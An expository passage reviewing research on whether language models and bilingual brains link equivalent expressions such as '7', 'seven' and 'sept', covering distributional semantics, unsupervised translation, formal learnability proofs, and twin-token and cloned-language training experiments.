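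Researchers test such models with *masked priming*, in which a word appears too briefly for people to notice, and they then respond to a second word. If the hidden word speeds up the response to its translation, the brain must have connected the two without deliberate translation. *Number of translations and translation direction in masked translation priming* (2024) tested people who spoke both English and Chinese, but one better than the other. A hidden word in their stronger language sped up responses to its translation by 98 milliseconds. A hidden word in their weaker language sped them up by only 7 milliseconds, too little to distinguish from chance. The effect was also smaller for words with several possible translations (37 milliseconds) than for words with only one (59 milliseconds).

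Kroll and Stewart's model can explain part of this, because in it a word in the weaker language does little to activate the concept. But the model also has a strong direct link from second-language words to their first-language translations, which makes it hard to explain why this link gave almost no help. The model also predicts that people translate faster into their first language than out of it, but *Effects of Directionality on Interpreting Performance* cites earlier studies that refute this. In *The effect of representational preference on second language lexical access* (2026), all three groups of learners translated newly learned words faster into the second language.

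*The Mental Lexicon Features of the Hakka-Mandarin Dialect Bilingual* explains the *sense model*, in which a word and its translation share some senses but each also has senses of its own. This fits the weaker priming found for words with several translations. Differences in sense should matter less for *sept* and "seven", which have few senses.

Brain scans provide a more direct test. Researchers train a decoder, much like the probes used on language models, to tell words in one language apart by the brain activity they cause, then test it on the translations. If a decoder trained on Dutch classifies the response to "horse" as *paard*, the two responses must share something other than sound, since the words sound quite different. Correia, Jansma and colleagues (2015), in *EEG decoding of spoken words in bilingual listeners*, used this design with Dutch speakers who were fluent in English.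 *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations* (2018) describes earlier experiments in which decoders succeeded across languages in several brain regions, for silent reading and listening.

The overlap between languages is real but modest. In *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* (2022), a decoder trained on English or Mandarin ranked the possible concepts for each word in the other language. It scored 0.65 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For mathematical concepts, it scored 0.67.

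In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025), Zada, Nastase and colleagues scanned native speakers of English, Chinese and French as they listened to the same story in their own languages. A program that had learned to predict one group's brain activity from the story's content could also predict the other groups'. This shows that speakers of different languages process meaning in similar ways, but not that a bilingual person uses one representation for both languages.

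*Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* (2026) comes closer to answering that question, with recordings from hippocampal neurons in a few people equally proficient in English and Spanish. Some neurons responded similarly to translations such as *tierra* and "earth", but PsyPost's *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages* reports that these were rare. Individual neurons mostly responded differently in the two languages. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*, the pattern of relationships among concepts across the whole population of neurons stayed the same. For example, "earth" might be equally close to "soil" and equally far from "music" in both languages, even though the neurons respond differently. The two languages would then share the relationships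 among concepts, and no single neuron would need to stand for any of them.

A few neurons respond to different expressions for the same thing within one language. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations* (2024) reports hippocampal cells that respond to a particular noun and again to a pronoun that refers back to it. A word like "she" can refer to different people, so these cells must be tracking what the pronoun refers to.

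### A fair standard for models

Nobody has found a single state in the human brain that "7", "seven" and *sept* all produce and that accounts for everything people do with the number. So it would be unfair to deny that a model has the concept because its internal states for the three expressions differ, or because different parts of the network handle them. A model also should not have to be perfect with every notation, since college students have trouble comparing decimals with relative frequencies. But people who know the words are very reliable with small numbers, so a model should be too.

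Some of the brain results would set too low a standard for models, because a decoder can beat chance across languages by detecting something broad, such as whether a word relates to mathematics. The test of common cause rightly requires more than that.

Researchers can also test cause and effect more thoroughly in a model than in a brain. The human experiment most like activation patching is the one with magnetic pulses, which pointed to separate representations. A model would pass this kind of test if it used one state for both languages. No one has yet shown that the human brain does this, so failing the test would not show that a model does worse than people.

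Passing the test would not show that a model thinks of seven as people do. Cantlon and colleagues point out that infants and animals can match the number of things they see with the number of sounds they hear, without words, and many researchers think that children build their understanding of numerals on this ability. A model trained only on text starts without it and has to learn from the text that "7", "seven" and *sept* belong together.

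## Can patterns of use reveal that two expressions mean the same?

A model trained only on text has to learn from *distributional statistics*, the record of which expressions occur in which contexts, and how often. The linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea linguists call the *distributional hypothesis*. The linguist J. R. Firth gave it a slogan in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

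"7" and "seven" name the same number, so on this hypothesis we might expect them to appear in similar contexts. Whether they do depends a great deal on the kind of text.

### Counting contexts

Suppose a small collection of text contains three expressions in three contexts, with these invented counts:

| | "_ days in a week" | "_ people at the table" | "_ + 1 =" |
|---|---|---|---|
| seven | 60 | 30 | 0 |
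| eight | 6 | 30 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 5 | 80 |

Each row is a vector, so we can calculate cosine similarities. For "seven" and "eight" the result is (60×6 + 30×30 + 0×0) / (√4500 × √936), or about 0.61. For "seven" and "7" it is (60×10 + 30×5 + 0×80) / (√4500 × √6525), or about 0.14. By this measure "seven" is much more like "eight" than like "7".

The low figure comes from the sums, where writers use digits. If the collection had less arithmetic and the counts for "7" were (40, 10, 30), the similarity between "7" and "seven" would be 0.79, well above the figure for "eight". The meaning of "7" is the same in both cases, so raw similarity reflects both what an expression means and the style of text it appears in.

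The original counts do contain a clue, because "seven" and "7" both occur twice as often with "days in a week" as with "people at the table", whereas "eight" occurs five times as often with "people at the table" as with "days in a week". If we leave out the sums, the similarity of "seven" and "7" is exactly 1. But a learner would first have to work out that their different frequencies in sums reflect a habit of writing and not a difference in meaning.

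Programs that learn word vectors use something more refined than raw counts. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) explains that one popular algorithm in effect compresses a table of *pointwise mutual information*. This is the logarithm of how many times more often a word and a context occur together than expected from their separate frequencies. In the table above, the expected counts with "days in a week" are about 31 for "seven" and 33 for "7". The actual counts are 60 and 10, so the measure is positive for "seven" and negative for "7". It corrects for how common each expression is, but not for style.

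Opposites also make it hard to infer sameness of meaning from similar use. "Hot" and "cold" both go with water, weather, drinks and taps, so their vectors tend to be similar. The vectors for "seven" and "eight" are similar too, because there can be seven or eight of almost anything. The contexts that separate such words may be rare, but training to predict the next token penalizes a model for ignoring them. A model that treated "seven" and "eight" as interchangeable would keep making errors on sentences about the number of days in a week.

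### Matching whole patterns

Relations among expressions are better evidence of shared meaning than the contexts of any one expression. In digits, 8 comes after 7 and 7 + 1 = 8, just as in words "eight" comes after "seven" and seven plus one is eight. A mapping that sends 7 to "seven", 8 to "eight" and so on turns every true statement in digits into a true statement in words. Swapping "seven" and "eight" in that mapping would make some of the resulting statements false. We can use these relations to match "7" with "seven" even if the two never occur in the same context.

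Conneau and colleagues used the idea to translate words without a dictionary. They started with a vector of 300 numbers for each word, which the program fastText had learned separately for each language from its Wikipedia. These vectors come only from text, but they are simpler than a language model's representations because each word has the same vector in every context.

To translate from English to French, they looked for a rotation *W*, possibly combined with a reflection, that would align the English vectors with the French ones. Such a transformation leaves all distances and angles unchanged, so it preserves the relations among the English words. A classifier learned to distinguish the rotated English vectors from the French ones, while training adjusted *W* to make the classifier fail. Once it was failing, the two sets of vectors roughly coincided.

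The researchers then used frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages as a provisional dictionary. If the matrices *X* and *Y* hold the vectors of the paired words, the best rotation *W* is the one that minimises ‖*WX* − *Y*‖, and there is an exact formula for it. A final adjustment penalised vectors that are close to many others, which would otherwise be chosen as the translation of too many words.

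They tested 1,500 words per language pair, with 200,000 possible answers for each, and compared the results with those of a rotation fitted to a dictionary of 5,000 words:

| English to | Correct without a dictionary | Correct with a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| French | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| Esperanto | 28.2% | 29.3% |

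For the western European languages, the dictionary made no real difference. Patterns of use within English and within French were enough to match most of the test words. The experiment does not cover "7" and "seven", because the vectors came from text with the digits removed.

The choice of text also mattered here. The method without a dictionary got 66.2% right from English to Italian with vectors from Wikipedia, but only 45.1% with vectors from a general collection of web pages. Conneau and colleagues suspected that Wikipedia did better because its articles have similar statistics in different languages.

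### Where the match breaks down

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried the method on languages that Conneau and colleagues had not included. It still translated 82% of words correctly from English to Spanish, but only 33% to 47% for Turkish, Hungarian and Polish, and less than 0.1% for Estonian, Finnish and Greek. A Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words also gave no correct translations, so the failure was not due to a lack of data.

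They also checked whether the patterns match. For each word in a sample, they recorded which other words in the sample were its nearest neighbours. Even for the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations, the resulting networks differed. In ten samples of English nouns and their Spanish translations, only one pair of networks was identical. Languages therefore match to varying degrees, and they found that how closely two languages matched predicted how well the method worked.

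Some of the failures, though, happened because the search missed structure that the languages shared. With different random starting points, Estonian, Finnish and Greek did about as well as Turkish in about one run in ten. And when Søgaard and colleagues replaced the classifier step with a starting dictionary of words spelled the same in both languages, accuracy rose to 31% for Estonian, 28% for Finnish and 43% for Greek. A later method supports this reading. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2020) reports accuracy of 14% to 56% between English and four distant languages, including Japanese, for which earlier methods had scored zero.

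According to *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (2019), two sets of word vectors have nearly the same structure only if the languages are similar and the texts cover similar topics. The vectors for digits and number words may therefore differ in structure, because digits and number words appear in very different texts.

More recent work translates between models instead of languages. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, studied encoders, models that turn a passage into one vector. Different encoders give incompatible vectors for the same passage. Their program, vec2vec, learned from two sets of a million English passages, with none in common, to convert one encoder's vectors into another's. One part of the training kept the relations between passages the same after conversion. Without it, accuracy on one pair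 of encoders fell from 91% to zero, though leaving out other parts was just as damaging.

Jha and colleagues then converted one encoder's vector for a new passage and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates was the other encoder's vector for that passage. For text-only encoders, the match was correct in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair. On medical records, which are very unlike the training passages, the figure fell to 1% for some pairs. For pairs that included CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, it ranged from zero to 72%. Training was unstable, and they reported the best of several attempts.

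These results suggest that different models arrange English passages in much the same way. Matching these arrangements is easier than matching those of two languages or notations, because both encoders were representing the same sort of English text.

### When more than one mapping fits

Relations can identify a mapping only if no other mapping preserves them. Suppose a learner has every true multiplication of positive whole numbers, once in digits and once in words, and nothing else. It could swap 5 with 7 throughout, so that 10 (2×5) changes places with 14 (2×7), 25 with 49, and so on. Every statement would stay true. For example, 2×5 = 10 would become 2×7 = 14. From multiplication alone, the learner could not tell whether "7" goes with "seven" or with "five". Including the addition 5 + 2 = 7 would rule out this swap, because it would become 7 + 2 = 5, which is false.

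The days of the week have a similar symmetry. If a learner knows only which day follows which, there are seven equally good ways to match *lundi*, *mardi* and the rest with the English names. Other facts, such as which days people have off work, break the tie. But these facts can mislead, since Sunday is an ordinary working day in Israel. Natural text has so many kinds of relations that perfect symmetries must be rare, but the clues that break an approximate symmetry may be weak or differ between communities.

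Even when two sets of representations have the same structure, a model might not use that structure. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *similarity*, where two languages have the same pattern of near and distant neighbours, from *alignment*, where the model also encodes what the languages have in common along the same directions. A probe trained on one language will work on the other only if the two are aligned.

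They trained small GPT-type models on artificial languages that shared abstract rules but had different symbols and different lower-level rules. Sentences and their translations had similar neighbours in the middle layers, even when a separate model had learned each language. Because the researchers already knew which sentences were translations, this result shows that the common pattern existed, but not that a learner could have found the pairs. In a single model trained on both languages, alignment appeared when enough of the training sentences mixed the two. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a related result for models that learn from paired views of the same thing instead of by predicting the next token. Under certain assumptions, the solutions learned from two media are the same except for a rotation, which still has to be found.

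Ordinary text contains many direct links between two notations, such as "seven (7) days" or a glossary entry, and a few of these can rule out all the wrong mappings. A language model learns both notations in one network, so it can use these links during training, unless experimenters remove them by giving it two copies of a language that are never mixed.

### What statements of equality can teach

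In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied mathematically how much a learner can work out about meaning from text that shows which expressions are equal. They were answering the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had argued in 2020 that nobody could learn what programs do from their source code alone. One reply was that source code often contains tests. A line such as `assert x == 3` states that two expressions have the same value, and programmers mostly write tests that pass.

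Merrill and colleagues replaced these lines with an *assertion oracle*. The learner can submit any two expressions and a context, and the oracle returns 1 if the expressions have the same value in that context and 0 otherwise. For instance, it returns 1 for "2+2" and "4", but it never gives the value of either expression.

A language is *strongly transparent* if each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. The language of whole-number sums, such as 2+6, is strongly transparent. A programming language with variables is not, because `x` can be 2 in one program and 5 in another. Ordinary text is not either, because "sept" may be French for seven or short for September.

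To *emulate* a language, a learner must pass a two-stage test. In the first stage, it must produce a representation of each expression, and it may consult the oracle to do so. In the second, a separate procedure without access to the oracle receives the representations of two expressions and a context, and must decide whether the expressions have the same value in that context. The procedure must be right about every pair in every context. If the learner does not know in advance which of several languages it faces, the same method must work for all of them.

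The main positive result is that a learner can emulate any strongly transparent language. The proof gives a method:

1. List all possible strings of characters in a fixed order, shortest first.
2. To represent an expression, go through the list and use the oracle to compare each string with it.
3. Stop at the first string with the same value, and use that string's position in the list as the representation.

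The search always ends because the list includes the expression itself. Two expressions receive the same number exactly when they have the same value. Under strong transparency, the oracle's results for expressions on their own also hold in every context, so the second procedure only has to check whether two numbers are equal.

In an invented language, "7", "VII", "seven", "sept" and "5+2" could always name the same number. If the list begins with the digits, the search stops at "7" for all five. "7" is then their *canonical form*, a standard expression that stands in for all the equivalent ones.

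The method would take impossibly long in practice, but it shows that a learner can group expressions correctly using only statements about which ones are equal. The learner would not find out from these statements how big seven is. A longer version of the proof would cover an oracle that also dealt with another relation, such as being less than. Whether any number of such relations amounts to a concept is a philosophical question.

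### A case no learner can solve

Merrill and colleagues also constructed a family of languages, called LEQ, that no learner can emulate. Each program in these languages defines a function, `leq()`, that checks whether some number *n* is less than *M*, and then prints either `leq()` or `True`. *M* is fixed within each language, but the learner does not know it, and it may be infinite.

The learner can query the oracle on whether `leq()` and `True` have the same value in the program with a particular *n*. Suppose it tries several numbers up to a million and the oracle returns 1 every time. *M* could be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001. The learner must eventually stop and produce its representations, which will be the same in both cases. But when *n* is two million, `leq()` equals `True` if *M* is infinite but not if *M* is 1,000,001. The second procedure receives identical information in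 the two cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. The same argument applies however large the numbers the learner tries, so no finite set of queries is enough.

The proof is valid, but its point is rather narrow. If *n* had an upper limit, the learner could find out all it needed about *M* by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 queries for a limit of a million. Someone who ran the programs and watched what they printed would face the same problem as the learner, since any finite number of results would fit both values of *M*, so the case doesn't show a special weakness of text. The proof also doesn't show that every language with context-dependent expressions is out of reach, because a learner that already knows which language it faces can emulate it, provided a computer can work out the values.

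### What the idealisations leave out

The learner in these proofs has big advantages over a language model. It chooses its own questions, can ask any number of them, and always gets correct results. A language model has to learn from whatever people happened to write, including their mistakes, and first has to learn that "equals", "is" and brackets can express equality. The learner in the proofs can also run any program, while a language model has to learn through small adjustments to its weights.

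In other ways, the proofs are too demanding. They require the learner to be right in every case, though people sometimes make mistakes. They also leave out most of the information in text, including the frequencies and patterns of context that made it possible to match English with French.

In the proofs, an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, whereas "the dog" in an English sentence can refer to different dogs on different days. Merrill and colleagues expect English to be harder, if anything, than their artificial languages, but they do not claim to have proved it. They also consider text written by many authors who disagree. If the oracle returned 1 whenever at least one author thought that two expressions were equal, even an infinite number of queries might not be enough to determine which expressions are equal.

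### Experiments with and without transparency

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether real networks could do what the proof shows is possible. They invented a language of logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not", and trained two models from scratch on about 819 million strings. Each string put an equals sign between two formulas with the same value, such as "(T and F) = (F or F)". The models had no other training data. One was built like GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and the other like RoBERTa, which fills in hidden tokens.

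The language was strongly transparent. For comparison, Wu and colleagues changed its rules so that the values of T and F depended on context. For instance, if "(not T)" was joined to another formula, T meant false inside that formula.

They tested the models in two ways. Probes had to decide from the models' internal states whether two new formulas had the same value, and some of these probes could pick out useful positions in the formula with an attention step. In the direct test, the model itself had to complete a string with T or F. Guessing would score 50%:

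| Model design and test | Transparent language | Context-dependent language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, simple probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-2, probe with attention | 100% | 82.5% |
| GPT-2, direct | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| RoBERTa, simple probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa, probe with attention | 63.8% | 49.7% |
| RoBERTa, direct | 95.4% | 50.4% |

The GPT-2 and RoBERTa designs both learned to evaluate formulas in the transparent language, though no training string gave a formula's value as a plain T or F. Context-dependence made the task harder for the GPT-2 design and impossible for the RoBERTa design, at least with this amount of training.

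The result depended heavily on how the training data presented equality. Whenever the data contained a string of the form *a* = *b*, Wu and colleagues also included *b* = *a*, *a* = *a* and *b* = *b*. Without these additions, the simple probe on the GPT-2 design scored 50.5%. With only *a* = *a* and *b* = *b* added, it scored 92.7%. Natural text rarely states that seven is seven, so it may be less useful for learning equality than this artificial language.

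Wu and colleagues then turned to opaque contexts in English, using the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT, two text-only models from before 2020. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are interchangeable. But "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" are not, because reports of wanting are opaque, like reports of belief. The researchers used only facts that the model could complete correctly when prompted.

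A probe classified simple pairs like these perfectly, but it could have done so by detecting verbs such as "wants". To prevent this, the researchers used "and" to join a sentence of each kind, then changed the wording in only one half. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT, no better than guessing. Cosine similarity did not distinguish the two kinds of pairs either.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The probes for English were simple, and in the logic experiment a simple probe scored 50.1% on a model that evaluated 95.4% of formulas correctly when tested directly. A probe at chance level can therefore miss information that the model has and uses. Wu and colleagues also think that people without training would call many of the opaque pairs equivalent. Further training on up to 10,000 labelled examples did not help either model, but with enough examples both reached almost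 100%, possibly by using a shortcut that the design had not ruled out.

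## Do models learn that two unrelated tokens are interchangeable?

Ordinary words are a poor test of whether a model can learn that two expressions mean the same thing, because hardly any two words are exactly interchangeable and natural text contains glossaries and other hints. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing an equivalent for every token in the vocabulary. They then know for certain which tokens are equivalent, and the model can learn this only from how the tokens occur in its training data. All the models in this section were trained only on text or strings of symbols, and most are small.

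### Random twins

In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave each token in a 16,000-token vocabulary a duplicate with its own number and its own random starting embedding. At each position in the training text, they used either the original or the duplicate, chosen at random with equal probability. If every word is one token, "there are seven days in a week" can appear in 128 different forms. They trained a model built like GPT-2, with 85 million weights besides its embeddings, on 1.2 billion tokens of English books altered this way, and trained the same kind of model on the normal text for comparison.

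They compared the models by *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the model's average error, −ln *p*, on a test text. A model with a perplexity of 22 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 22 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. No model can predict which twin a coin toss will pick, so the researchers added the two twins' probabilities together before scoring the doubled model.

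The normal model had a perplexity of 21.9 and the doubled model 22.7. Each twin occurs half as often as the original token did, so a useful comparison is a normal model trained on half the text, which reached 25.3. The doubled model did much better than that, so most of what it learned from one twin must have carried over to the other. The transfer was imperfect, because the doubled model needed roughly 17% more text to match the normal one. A model about three times larger also did slightly worse with doubling (16.7 against 16.3), and the disadvantage stayed about the same with up to three times as much text.

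After training, the embeddings of twins had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. The similarity was higher for frequent tokens, whose embeddings were updated more often during training. In a further experiment, only half the vocabulary had twins, and doubling hurt the rarest tokens most.

Schäfer and colleagues also ran a version of the transfer test. They fine-tuned the doubled model (trained it further) on GLUE, a set of language comprehension tests, using only one twin from each pair and leaving the embeddings unchanged. The model then scored 71% both with those twins and with the others, which it had not seen during fine-tuning. The normal model scored 72%.

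A model can receive two tokens as unrelated numbers and still learn to treat them almost identically. This is strong evidence against assuming that a model must treat tokens differently because it receives them as different inputs. But the twin tokens occurred in exactly the same contexts, and "7" and "seven" do not.

### "now" and "Now"

Real vocabularies contain many near-duplicates, tokens that differ only in a space, a capital letter or a plural "s". Schäfer and colleagues found that merging them would shrink the vocabulary of GPT-4 by 43%, that of Claude 2.1 by 46% and that of the first two Llama models by 35%. The doubling experiment suggests that if these near-duplicates were perfect duplicates, merging them could reduce the training text needed by up to 10%.

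Merging tokens that differ only in capitals, spaces or plurals made the models worse. When all pairs that differ in capitals, such as "now" and "Now", shared one token, perplexity rose from 21.50 to 21.87, about as much as if the researchers had removed 10% of the training text.

The likely reason is that the differences carry information. The capital in "Now" often marks the start of a sentence, which helps to predict what follows. A space can matter even more, because "he" with a space before it is usually a pronoun, while "he" without one may be part of "breathe". Of 100 pairs that differ only in a space, the researchers found that just 53 had highly similar meanings. The model's embeddings reflected such differences, with an average similarity of about 0.4 for near-duplicates, half the figure for artificial twins.

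They then kept the capitalized and lowercase tokens merged but added one extra vector to the input wherever the original token had a capital. Perplexity fell back to 21.45, within the margin of error of the unmerged model's. The model could share what "now" and "Now" have in common as long as it could still tell them apart.

A writer's choice between "7" and "seven" is a clue to the kind of text, so we should expect a good model's embeddings of the two to have a similarity well below 1, even if the model has learned that both name the same number.

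### Cloned languages

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, also made a copy of every token, but they wrote each sequence of text entirely in either the original vocabulary or the copy. This creates two languages with the same grammar, meanings and statistics but no tokens in common. The model never sees both languages in the same passage.

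They used the same kind of small GPT-2 model and 1.2 billion tokens in total, except where the table shows less:

| Training text | Perplexity on the commonest clone | Perplexity on a rarer clone |
|---|---|---|
| One language, all the text | 21.9 | |
| One language, half the text | 25.3 | |
| One language, a tenth of the text | 48.4 | |
| Two clones, 50/50 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Two clones, 90/10 | 22.5 | 32.8 |
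| Ten clones in equal shares | about 35.6 | about 35.6 |
| Ten clones, one with half the text | 24.6 | 33.4 |

With a 50/50 split, the model did slightly worse on each clone than a model trained on only that half of the text. It had gained nothing from the other clone, and having to store both seems to have hurt its performance. The embeddings of matching tokens had an average similarity of 0.02, hardly more than for random pairs.

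Matching tokens had much more similar internal states in the middle layers than embeddings, with similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9. It is unclear whether this reflects a link that is absent from the embeddings, because the researchers gave no figure for unrelated tokens at those layers, and states in one model can point in similar directions for reasons unrelated to meaning. The perplexities show little benefit from whatever the clones shared.

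The result was very different with the 90/10 split, where the rarer clone reached a perplexity that would normally take about twice as much text in that language. The similarity of matching embeddings rose to 0.28, according to the main text, although an appendix gives this figure for a 95/5 split. The researchers also compared the corrections that training would make after the same sentence in each clone. Their average similarity was 0.53 with the 90/10 split and 0.07 with the 50/50 split, so learning from one clone was much more likely to help with the other under the 90/10 split.

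When ten clones had equal shares of the text, each also benefited from the others, doing about as well as a single language with 1.7 times as much text. When one clone had half the text, the other nine did even better, although each had only 67 million tokens instead of 120 million.

More training widened the difference between balanced and unbalanced text. With three times as much text, the 50/50 split hurt performance even more. With four times as much, the 90/10 split beat the 50/50 split on both clones, including the one that had lost most of its text. A model with about 300 million weights showed the same pattern.

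Imbalance during training can help even if both clones end up with equal shares. The researchers ran a 90/10 split for half the training and then reversed it. With three times the usual text, perplexity was 21.5 on one clone and 19.3 on the other, compared with 22.2 on both with a 50/50 split throughout. Switching completely from one clone to the other did not work, because the model forgot the one it had learned first.

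For English and French, the results are inconclusive. With separate vocabularies and a 90/10 split, French gained only the equivalent of 5% more text. With a vocabulary that merged the tokens the two languages share, the gain was 27%, but it disappeared with longer training. Larger models gained more. Internal states for English and French were no more alike when the text was unbalanced, so we can't conclude that imbalance made the model link the two languages.

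### Why twins align and clones don't

Twins occur in the same contexts, since either one may appear in any sentence and next to either version of any other token. Training therefore corrects their embeddings in much the same way. A clone's tokens, however, occur only next to other tokens of that clone, so a model would have to compare the whole pattern of relations in each clone to match "seven" in one with "seven" in the other.

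This explanation is inferred from the studies' designs, but it has some support. Both studies also trained word2vec, a simple method that learns one vector per word from nearby words. It aligned twins even more closely than the GPT models did, so shared contexts are enough to align twins without a Transformer. With clones, it did not align matching words better as the imbalance grew. The researchers thought this might be because it had no weights that both clones shared.

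Synonyms such as "lawyer" and "attorney" occur in much the same English sentences, while "seven" and *sept* usually occur in texts in different languages. "7" and "seven" fall somewhere in between, since they tend to occur in different kinds of text but can also occur in the same paragraph.

### Larger models and invented facts

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used the cloned-language design on a larger scale in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They trained models with 360 million and 7 billion weights on two clones of English in equal shares, and added invented facts to the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each clone. They then used multiple-choice questions to test what the models had learned.

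They fitted the equation

accuracy in clone A = α + β_A × (appearances in A) + β_B × (appearances in B)

and reported 100 × β_B / β_A. A score of 100% means that reading a fact in clone B helps the model answer in clone A as much as reading it in A. A score of 0% means that it doesn't help at all. The average over both directions was −2.6% for the smaller model and −1.5% for the larger one. These are effectively zero, as small negative scores can come from noise. Even when the clones had the same text, apart from the invented facts, the score was −0.1%.

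The two clones' embeddings had a similar structure, and a linear transformation could largely align them, but without it the embeddings of matching tokens did not correspond. The model had learned the same pattern twice. A researcher could have used that pattern to match the clones, as Conneau and colleagues did with English and French, but the model did not.

Gaber and colleagues then kept part of each matching pair of embeddings identical throughout training. The score was only 8.6% when the pairs shared 20% of their embeddings, but 82.7% when they shared 50%. When matching tokens instead started with identical embeddings that training could change freely, the score was 78.6%, so training had weakened but not destroyed the match.

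These are the clearest negative results for the view that a model will connect any two expressions with the same pattern of use. But the experiments used equal shares of text, and the smaller study found that an unequal split helped. They also tested whether the model could recall a fact, which may be harder than using shared grammar or predicting common words.

### Relations that settle the match

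Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, got different results with numbers. They trained a one-layer model on arithmetic in two languages that shared no tokens. Each language had tokens for the numbers from 0 to 112, and sums wrapped round after 112, as hours on a clock do after 12.

When the model learned only addition, its internal states for the same answer in the two languages had an average similarity of 0.015. Addition alone does not determine which tokens match, because there are 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers and keep every sum true. For example, doubling every number turns 3 + 4 = 7 into 6 + 8 = 14.

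When the model also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, the similarity rose to 0.843. This task rules out all the wrong relabellings. Doubling turns 50 into 100 and 60 into 120, which wraps round to 7. The true statement that 60 is larger than 50 would then become the false statement that 7 is larger than 100.

Subtraction had a more limited effect. It identifies zero, because any number minus itself is zero, but the other numbers could still be relabelled. The researchers likewise found alignment for zero but not for the other numbers.

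This experiment is the closest of these to the case of "7" and "seven". The model aligned two sets of numerals with no glossary, no shared tokens and equal training in both languages. But it is not always enough for the relations between tokens to determine which ones match, because English has a great many relations and the GPT models still failed to align two clones of it. Repetition may be part of the explanation, since the arithmetic model went through its entire training set 50,000 times, whereas the small GPT-2 models read their main training text only once. No experiment here has tested the effect of repetition directly.

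### What else links two languages

BERT, a model that fills in hidden tokens, linked a language to its clone before anyone tried the experiment on GPT-2. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained BERT models on English and "Fake-English", a copy of English written in characters that no other language used. They then fine-tuned a model, in Fake-English only, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It scored 78.0% in Fake-English and 77.5% in English, where guessing would score about 33%. In models that paired English with Spanish, Hindi or Russian, replacing English with Fake-English lowered the score by at most 1.4 points.

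Even so, the model may not have treated the languages as interchangeable. K and colleagues also tested a model on pairs of sentences, one in Fake-English and the other in Spanish. Accuracy was 57.9% or 61.1%, depending on which sentence came first, compared with 70.9% when both were in Spanish. The model could apply what it had learned to each language separately, but it was worse at comparing sentences across them.

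Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, looked for what made the link possible. They trained a much smaller BERT on an easy-to-read New Testament and a Fake-English copy. For each word and sentence, they checked whether the nearest one in the other language was its counterpart. They averaged four such scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Change to the model or text | Average score |
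|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Different verses in each language | 0.25 |
| Separate position codes for each language | 0.30 |
| Separate position codes and special tokens, and no random replacement words | 0.12 |
| A much larger model | 0.58 |
| A much larger model with separate position codes | 0.01 |
| Fake-English sentences written backwards | 0.01 |

BERT has a little overlap between two languages even when they have no words in common. They share position codes, which mark where a token comes in its sequence, and special tokens, which mark things such as the start of a sequence. BERT's training also occasionally replaces one word with another, which can put a word from one language into a sentence in the other.

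Training on translated text made a large difference, even though the model wasn't told which verses matched. The model trained on different verses also predicted words less well, so its lower score may partly reflect a weaker model. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) varied the share of facts that appeared in both of its artificial languages. Models that did equally well within each language could differ greatly in how well they answered across languages. One model answered questions about years perfectly across languages, but not questions about cities.

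Word order also mattered. Writing Fake-English backwards destroyed the link, even though it preserves which words occur together. K and colleagues found that accuracy in transferring from Fake-English to Hindi fell from 59.6% to 43.1% when they shuffled the words as thoroughly as their method allowed. It was barely above guessing when they used random strings of words with the right frequencies.

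The evidence on *limited capacity* is mixed. Dufter and Schütze thought that a model with spare capacity can store each language separately, whereas a small model has to reuse what the languages share. The benefit from ten clones fits this idea. But K and colleagues found that deeper models transferred better even when the number of weights stayed about the same, and that adding weights beyond a certain point made little difference. In the larger cloned-English experiment, the model with 360 million weights did no better than the one with 7 billion.

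Shared tokens hardly mattered for BERT in the experiments by K and colleagues, but they mattered a good deal for models that predict the next token. In the smaller cloned-language study, perplexity improved noticeably when the two clones shared even a small part of their vocabulary. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) tested whether a grammatical rule learned in one language would carry over to another. This transfer nearly vanished when the languages had separate vocabularies, but sharing 1,000 tokens restored it late in training.

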